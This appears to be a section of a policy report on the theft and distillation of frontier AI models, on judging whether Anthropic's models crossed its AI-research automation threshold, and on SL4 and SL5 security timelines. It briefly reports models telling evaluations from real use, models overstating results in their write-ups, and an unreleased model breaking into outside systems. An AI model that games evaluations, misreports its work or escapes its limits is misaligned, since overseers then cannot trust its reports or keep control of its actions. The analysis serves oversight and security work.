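Stealing a model is worth only as much as the model adds to what the thief could get otherwise. The most obvious alternative is a model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that such models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and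 about as well on simulated networks as one from November 2025.

This gives a rough estimate of the lead that a thief would gain:

lead = months stolen before release + gap to open models − months needed to get the model running

The table assumes that the thief needs one month to set the model up, and that the gap stays where AISI measured it.

| When the thief takes the model | Lead with a four-month gap | Lead with a seven-month gap |
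|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3 months |

The same model, with the same score, could give a state a nine-month lead or no lead at all. A state whose own developers have unpublished models would gain less than the table shows. If those models were two months ahead of the best downloadable one, every lead in the table would be two months shorter.

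AI models can improve a lot in seven months. In April the best model got through a weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts, and by November the best model got through a hardened one every time. If open models trail the best models by seven months, a thief in November could have gained the November level of skill by stealing a model, or the April level by using an open one. The lead gained by theft would be temporary, so a state that wanted to keep it would have to steal each new generation.

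These figures cover only hacking. AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards, so the gap could widen again.

Distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers) is another alternative to theft. Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese companies since February, and it gives counts for five of them.

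| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | About 20,000 |

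Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself. But *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also warned in September that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models.

Distillation may already have narrowed the gap that AISI measured, because Zhipu, which made GLM-5.2, is one of the companies on Anthropic's list. Subtracting something for distillation from the leads in the table would count it twice.

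Distillation also works least well on the models most worth stealing. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to models with weaker ones. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. A state that wants those models' capabilities has to steal the weights or wait for someone to build an equivalent without distilling them.

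Blocking distillation makes theft more attractive. If better defences returned the gap to ten months, the upper figure for 2025, stealing a model three months before release would be worth a year's lead.

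## Whether a crossing can be established

A trigger also fails if nobody can tell whether a model has met it. The best example to examine is the automation of AI research, because Anthropic published two reports on it in 2026 and METR, an outside organization, reviewed both. Each time, Anthropic and METR agreed that the immediate risk was low, but they disagreed about how well the evidence supported that conclusion. In November, METR said that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's threshold by July.

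### A survey of 16 employees

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from able to do all such research itself. Anthropic had admitted the same month that these judgements were becoming harder to make and more subjective. By then its models were getting top marks on most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it.

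Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

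METR objected that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 30 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer and the result would have looked unanimous, even though a 30 per cent chance is not very low.

Staff also read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results, though METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. METR's own trials with software developers also led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

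METR also objected to the argument itself, and better survey questions would not have answered that objection. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But a model that wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction might speed up progress enormously without full automation. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

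METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a field of science. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Months of public use provide good evidence about a released model, but that evidence comes far too late to help decide how to guard it.

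METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to specify that the software improvements were "modest", so it wrote a second version of the review without those two complaints. Both versions included its objections to the survey's main question and to the overall argument. METR published both versions on 8 May, about a month after Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had appeared in outside tests, but neither covered that model.

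### Saturated tests and a new one

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports the company's own figure as more than 80 per cent.

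Anthropic had also built a harder test, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

| Model | CoBench score |
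|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |
| Estimated score of a model that could replace the research staff | 85% |

This test is better evidence than the survey because its problems are real and have known answers. But finding out why an experiment failed is only part of a researcher's job, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can decide which experiment is worth running. The 85 per cent line is Anthropic's own estimate, and no model has reached it, so nobody has been able to check whether a model with that score could replace the staff.

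CoBench and the company's capability index also give different results for Model 2. It scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal research and didn't try to give it a wide range of other skills. A regulator using the index would have seen a routine update rather than the big step towards automated research that CoBench indicated.

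The August report also partly met METR's request for evidence about other fields, although some of that evidence was very thin. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence for robotics consisted of one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up research by 10 per cent.

### Just under two or just over

According to Benzinga, Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold.

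The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was a fair summary of its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold.

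METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It is most worried about a far greater acceleration, in which effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A model could therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

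On the same day, METR published a much larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They then compared the pace of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 with the pace since.

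| How METR estimated the pace | Result, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

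The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. Read loosely as a range of probabilities, it gives a roughly even chance that the true figure is above 2. News coverage was more definite. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but the article's opening sentence omitted the qualification that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

More measurements would narrow the interval, but they take time. Epoch AI measured a normal pace of about 1.2 index points a month for the best models, so doubled progress would add another 1.2. Its margin of error for a single model, o3, was about 1.6 points either way, so a month of doubled progress could go undetected. Even after three months, the extra gain would be only about 3.5 points.

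The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the increase would by itself have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so the whole 1.9 counts towards the threshold. But in the August report, Anthropic described the threshold as a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D". If AI has to account for the whole doubling, 1.7 falls clearly short. The policy also requires that the trend looks likely to accelerate further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

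METR's verdict on the July models came 16 weeks after the date it applied to. If the pace of progress really had doubled, those 16 weeks were equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace.

### Asking a model to invent something

Outside researchers have tested models' research ability more directly, and the results look much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

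The design is strong because the models could not look up the answer, and the human method gave a definite standard to compare them with. But it covers a single invention, and it is hard to repeat because testing each new generation of models requires a discovery that nobody has published. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

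In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits what METR (2026) found with Mythos 5 in June. The model could solve some software tasks that no public model had solved before, yet on an open-ended project it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

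### How weak inventors can double the pace

A model that achieves 2 per cent of a human invention may still help double a company's progress. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, according to Anthropic (2026), and Anthropic was using Mythos 5 heavily in July, when it estimated the speed-up at close to two.

The results are compatible because Epoch AI measured what a model could invent alone, while METR measured how fast a company improved with people choosing what to try. Suppose a laboratory's researchers have plenty of ideas but can test only 100 a month. If one in 50 works, they make two useful discoveries a month. If AI writes the code and analyses the results so that they can test 200, they make four, even though the AI contributed none of the ideas.

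METR reached both kinds of conclusion about almost the same models. In September it thought that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it called this judgement uncertain. The 11-week study that found progress had roughly doubled included an early version of that model. Doubled progress can meet Anthropic's threshold without full replacement, so a weak result on invention cannot show that a model is below the threshold.

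METR's figure is the better guide to what a state would gain from stealing a model's weights if it has good researchers of its own, and Epoch AI's result is the better guide if it doesn't.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has drawn the most dramatic conclusion from signs of a speed-up. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast therefore depends on measurements like METR's and can't confirm them. It is also more about what models will do next year than about which threshold they have already crossed.

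### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with rapid acceleration. Others think it is a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

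The share of code written by Claude is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form that chips can run, have produced almost all machine code for decades, and programmers moved on to other work. If AI coding is like that, the share could reach 100 per cent while people remained as necessary as ever. But if models can also learn to choose the experiments, a high share of code is a step towards replacing the researchers.

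The overall pace is more informative, but each side can explain that too. Someone who expects full automation will see a rate of 1.9 as the start of a steeper curve. A sceptic will see a one-off gain from automating the easy parts, with further progress limited by the parts AI can't do. Only another year or two of data could show which is right, and a trigger is supposed to work before then. Even inside Anthropic, where far more data is available than the public has, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the company's own researchers were very uncertain.

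### The developer as judge

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its threshold, and what outsiders can contribute depends heavily on the access it gives them.

| What METR assessed | What it had to work with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 38 hard software tasks, a separate research task and a little information from Anthropic | Probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but no upper limit on its abilities |
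| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten working days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low |
| The whole company, August to October | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Progress about twice as fast as before |

The short evaluations were poorly suited to detecting a doubling, because each concentrated on the abilities of a single model. In June METR relied mainly on its own tests, but for the September evaluation METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and named information from Anthropic as a main basis. Anthropic then correctly cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment, but a reader could easily think this confirmation was more independent than it was.

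Tests also become less informative when models recognise them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't say so.

Outsiders have the least access to models that a company never releases. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic used it heavily for coding, other agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. This is an ordinary research practice and doesn't suggest that Anthropic was hiding anything. But the public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

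But a rival state that stole Model 2 in July would have had a better research model than anyone could buy from Anthropic, and outsiders would have known nothing about it until the report came out in August. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models during its 11 weeks at the company.

Developers' incentives make this problem more serious. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another reason to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but still below the threshold. An honest company could sensibly behave this way, but an auditor would have nothing definite to check. He wants companies to keep to their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, and to set a much higher bar for loosening the rules while a decision is pending.

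### Disclosure and outside evaluators

METR's recommendations to Anthropic in its first review would be cheap to adopt. METR recommended that staff surveys let people give any probability, or at least offer an answer such as "below 1 per cent". It also recommended that the surveys include more people, use neutral wording, and state how long each person had used the model. METR further suggested tracking the efficiency of the company's algorithms and its spending on each input to research. Those figures could reveal an acceleration earlier than a survey, and an auditor could compare them with the company's records.

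A reviewer's independence depends partly on who controls publication. For the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR wanted Anthropic to be able to remove only sensitive information. By November, Anthropic had a right to redact, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had used it. METR took no payment for the 11-week study, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

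Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because publishing the methods behind a speed-up would give rivals some of what they might otherwise steal. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports a figure of 2.

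A second evaluator with the same access could check the private report without making anything public. So could a government office with staff cleared to read it, which would extend Kaplan's proposal for outside auditors inside the companies. The office would help most with unreleased models, and it could also require the developer to report a new internal model when the developer's employees begin using it, instead of months later.

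Anthropic already has part of such an arrangement. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the trust has the power to approve the reviewers. It did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its larger study, but a review that depends on the company's cooperation is weaker than one the company can't refuse.

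### Proving a crossing or ruling it out

None of these reforms would turn 1.9 into a definite yes or no, so a policy also has to specify what happens when the answer is unclear. If a trigger requires proof that a model has crossed the line, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is not enough, and the developer can carry on as before. If the developer must instead prove that the model has not crossed it, the developer has to strengthen protection on the same evidence. A roughly even chance of a crossing does not establish one, but it is a good reason to act if missing a crossing would do several times as much harm as a false alarm.

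However, if developers must rule out a crossing, they may be unable to do so once models get top marks on the available tests. Every new frontier model would then need the stronger protection, whether or not a state had reason to steal it.

Anthropic found a practical way round this problem for a different safeguard. It had promised to write a detailed case about the risk of sabotage by its models once one of them could do the work of an entry-level researcher. When that became too hard to judge, it committed to writing such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Showing that one model is clearly more capable than another is much easier than showing that it could replace a researcher. Anthropic could be cautious because a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary report, whereas a false alarm under a security trigger could mean a year of SL4 restrictions.

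## Which protection a trigger should demand, and how early

The burden of a false alarm depends on what protection the trigger requires. When the trigger is the automation of AI research, the three leading developers require quite different protections, and none of them names SL5.

| Developer | Security at the lower threshold | Security at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No lower threshold | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
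| Google, April 2026 | SL3 | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's own "High" standard | No further development until OpenAI has specified a "Critical" standard |

Google uses RAND's level numbers and the goals behind them, but not RAND's lists of controls. RAND lists four independent layers of security for SL4, but an auditor who found two at Google could not conclude that Google had missed its target. Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, so it could stay at SL3 if every rival did.

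For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends only "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded attackers other than states. It accepts that states might want such a model, but it expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. If the concern is theft by states, this level falls far short of what is needed. Google says its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

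OpenAI's written policy is much stricter about the most capable hacking models. It requires the company to halt development at "Critical" in cybersecurity, as in AI research, until it has specified adequate controls. In August 2026, as the Astra model neared that level, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

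So a company can slow down as it approaches a threshold. But an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into outside systems during internal testing, and that incident might have led OpenAI to make the same changes without any threshold. OpenAI was also mainly trying to prevent its models from escaping, although tighter access helps prevent theft too.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A halt is a definite requirement, but a security team can't start building protections to a standard until someone writes it.

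### Why Anthropic does not promise SL4 alone

Anthropic describes a collective-action problem in which one developer stops to add protection while others carry on. The developers with the weakest protection would then set the pace of development, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

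The argument has some force for theft in particular, because a thief can choose the easiest target. Suppose that three developers have equally good models and that a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing each one in a given year (invented figures, and the three attempts are independent). The chance that the state gets at least one is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66 per cent

If one developer cuts its own risk to 3 per cent, the state's overall chance falls only to

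1 − 0.97 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 52 per cent

If all three developers add the extra security, the total risk falls to 9 per cent. A developer that acts alone bears the full cost of its extra security but removes only about a fifth of the total risk.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that is well ahead, since a state that can't steal the leader's model has to settle for a worse one. For that case, Anthropic separately promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Companies rarely have clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, so the promise may seldom apply.

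Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old commitment was also conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its protection if competitors did not match it. Anthropic used to start from strong protection that it could relax, but now it starts from weaker protection that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters for security that takes years to build, because a company that waits for its rivals before starting may still be building it when the model is finished.

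Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, mainly because Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of safety goals. They still fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they think Anthropic could promise more by itself, such as minimum staffing or spending on its goals. Such promises are a good answer to the collective-action problem, because a company could pay for the slow parts of SL4 in advance without slowing its research, and make only the disruptive parts depend on what its rivals do.

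METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July, but the company's August risk report left advanced state attackers out of scope. This does not break Anthropic's policy, because the policy addresses SL4 to the whole industry. The trigger may have been met months ago, but it has not led to the protection attached to it.

### Commitments that an outsider could check

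Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each policy to pair a measurable level of risk, such as a test score at which a model becomes dangerous, with a measurable level of control that the developer must then achieve. A developer that can't achieve that level of control should pause development or deployment. For theft, the level of control is a target for containment.

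Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that policies often relied on words like "severe" or "as appropriate", and that several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

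These scores rate what companies wrote, not their actual security. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies but kept the features that Stelling and colleagues criticise, including comparison with competitors. A developer also has a legal reason to stay vague, because California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a promise of SL4 is much easier to violate than a promise of appropriate security.

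A numerical containment target would be hard to verify at the highest levels. Suppose that a policy required an SL4 attack to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of success. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would have to survive 59 realistic test attacks in a row:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

The tests could cost $590 million if each used the full $10 million that RAND budgets for an SL4 attacker. Developers will probably have to test individual layers of protection and estimate the overall protection from the results, and others could dispute that estimate. Developers could still commit to limits that an outsider can measure, such as how many people have access to the weights or how fast data can leave the storage system.

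### SL4 or SL5

Anthropic and Google recommend SL4 for a model that can automate AI research. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, name protecting a laboratory that is approaching that point as a primary use for SL5. They wrote the first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading developers.

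RAND separates SL4 from SL5 by how badly a state wants the weights, and the case for SL5 follows from that distinction. IFP, an American think tank, expects foreign governments to make stealing such a model a priority because they could use it to automate their own AI training. If IFP is right, the theft will be among the few attacks a state prioritises most, and the model will need SL5 rather than SL4.

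The case for SL4 rests mostly on what companies can achieve. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says standards like SL5 are not currently possible. Google accepts that even SL4 may substantially hinder innovation. These are good reasons not to demand SL5 now, but they don't make SL4 strong enough for a model that arrives in two years.

People also disagree about whether SL5 would work. In one online exchange, a supporter defined success as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. A sceptic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could achieve even 80 per cent for a file in regular use, and that RAND's list left out many standard spying techniques. The sceptic also expected companies to reject the isolation and supply-chain requirements, adopt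 something much weaker, and claim it was equivalent.

Two years may be longer than one model needs, since freely downloadable models may catch up sooner. If the risk is constant, an 80 per cent chance of holding out for two years is equivalent to about 89 per cent for one year:

√0.8 ≈ 0.89

A developer would still have to protect each successor, and a second determined state would raise the risk again. If two states each had a 20 per cent chance of success over two years, the chance that neither succeeded would be 64 per cent.

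The sceptic may well be right about these odds, but they are a poor reason to stay at SL3. To steal the weights from a developer at SL4, a leading cyber power would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, and weaker states may have no method that would work.

### Setting the level by who is outside an agreement

Anthropic proposes that developers should protect their weights against the strongest plausible attacker that does not belong to a credible, industry-wide safety agreement. Members of the agreement would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

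If the United States and China both joined an agreement, American developers would mainly have to stop other states and criminals, and SL4 might be enough for that. Without an agreement, they also have to stop China, and the same rule implies SL5 for a model that China would want badly enough. Anthropic's own figure of roughly SL4 therefore looks low for present conditions.

The rule gives governments a reason to negotiate, since an agreement would save their developers a great deal of money and inconvenience. But a state could sign and keep spying, and the victim might never notice the theft. A government can also leave an agreement in a day, while its former partners would need years to build SL5. Developers would be safer preparing for any state that might be outside the agreement by the time the protection is ready.

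Such an agreement is still a long way off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but a hotline would not stop either country from stealing the other's models.

### What takes longest to build

In their first draft, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues focus on requirements that developers must plan years ahead. They conclude that having the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now".

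One reason to require protection early is that some of it is part of the building. The draft adapts the American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that admit one person at a time. A company can't easily add these features to a data centre already full of working machines.

Chips may take even longer. SL5 needs confidential computing built into the AI chips that can withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. Such features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to persuade the chipmaker to include them while the chip is still being designed.

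Vetting staff is also slow. The draft sorts employees into five levels of vetting, and only those at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, always in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of the disconnected network with a physical limit on outgoing data. Each enclave would have to fit within one building, and larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might then be impossible, although Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff could perhaps carry updates between sites once a day. A company that plans to link several data centres for its 2028 training runs is therefore already making a decision about SL5, even if its security team isn't involved.

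FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training so they can recover from a crash.

### When the work has to start

Suppose that SL5 takes two to three years to build, which fits the Task Force's dates, and that building starts only when a model can automate AI research.

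| When the capability arrives | When building should have started | When SL5 is ready if building starts on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| Mid-2028 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| Mid-2032 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | Mid-2034 to mid-2035 |

The AI Futures Project expects the capability in 2027. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated 2028, and that a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In every row, a trigger set at the capability itself would leave the model without SL5 for two to three years. In the first two rows, it is already too late to start work on SL5 in time, because a developer that began in December 2026 would finish between December 2028 and December 2029.

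In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, similarly concludes that SL5 will probably come after automated AI research unless something changes. It aims to prepare the slow parts in advance, so that a developer could switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

Even then, somebody has to decide. If the verdict comes after 16 weeks, as METR's did for Anthropic's July models, and switching on SL5 takes another six months, the model is exposed for about ten months. If a state had a 30 per cent chance per year of stealing it during that time, the total risk would be

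1 − 0.7^(10/12) ≈ 26 per cent

With a gap of two and a half years, it would be

1 − 0.7^2.5 ≈ 59 per cent

Preparation removes more than half the risk in this example. To remove the rest, the developer would have to switch on SL5 before anyone had established that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Earlier warnings

A developer can act sooner by setting an additional threshold below the one it cares about. Google uses "alert thresholds" to identify when a model may reach a critical level before the company next assesses it. Although this helps with planning a release, the interval between two assessments is far too short for planning a building.

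OpenAI says that by the time a model meets its lower threshold for AI research, the company must have made significant progress on the large security investments it will need at the higher one. This ties an early measurement to work that takes a long time, as a trigger for state-grade security should. But "significant progress" could mean a signed construction contract or only a presentation of plans.

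The best models in late 2026 may already have passed the warning thresholds. A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would arguably meet Google's lower threshold. A threshold had to be triggered in 2026 to give two years' warning of a capability arriving in 2028.

An earlier threshold also causes more false alarms, but they need not be expensive. A company could reserve a site and agree on security features with a chipmaker at the first warning, start building at a later one, and move its researchers into the isolated network only at the last. If the capability never arrived, the company would lose some money on a building but avoid the years of inconvenience that make SL5 so unattractive. This would work better than imposing every restriction at a single threshold, because the slowest steps are not the ones that disrupt research most.

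### Building before any trigger

The simplest way to be ready is to build the slow parts of the protection without waiting for a model to reach a threshold. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. He says that having the option doesn't slow AI development, although using it might.

The cost depends heavily on scale. According to RAND estimates cited by IFP, a secure data centre that runs models but does not train them would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. The proof of concept would cost less than training GPT-4 did. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

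IFP and Nevo both suggest that a small facility could serve as an emergency refuge for a model that turned out to be dangerous. Such a facility is worth having, but moving a copy of the weights into it doesn't protect the copies left outside. The developer would have to delete those and stop using the model elsewhere. A model that does AI research is most useful when thousands of copies run at once, so the developer would be under great pressure to keep running it in ordinary data centres.

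There is a reasonable case for waiting. Google says it can't always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond today's frontier, and some of the draft SL5 standard depends on solving open problems, such as how to reliably detect harmful content in training data. A company that builds too soon might fit out a data centre for a way of training models that nobody uses by 2029. The capability may also not arrive until the 2030s, or may be worth less to a thief than its supporters expect.

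The arguments for waiting are much stronger for some parts of SL5 than for others. Software and monitoring rules will change, and a developer can write them late. Thick walls, vetted staff and tamper-resistant chips take the longest to put in place and would be useful with almost any training method, so delaying them saves little unless the whole project proves unnecessary.

For example, suppose that preparing the slow parts costs $2 billion and halves the risk of theft from 60 to 30 per cent if the capability arrives within three years, which has a one-in-three chance. The preparation then prevents a theft with a probability of

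1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1

and is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $20 billion of harm. All of these figures are invented, but a government that regards a broad military and economic advantage as being at stake would presumably put the harm higher than that. A company might not, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

### A government-led sprint

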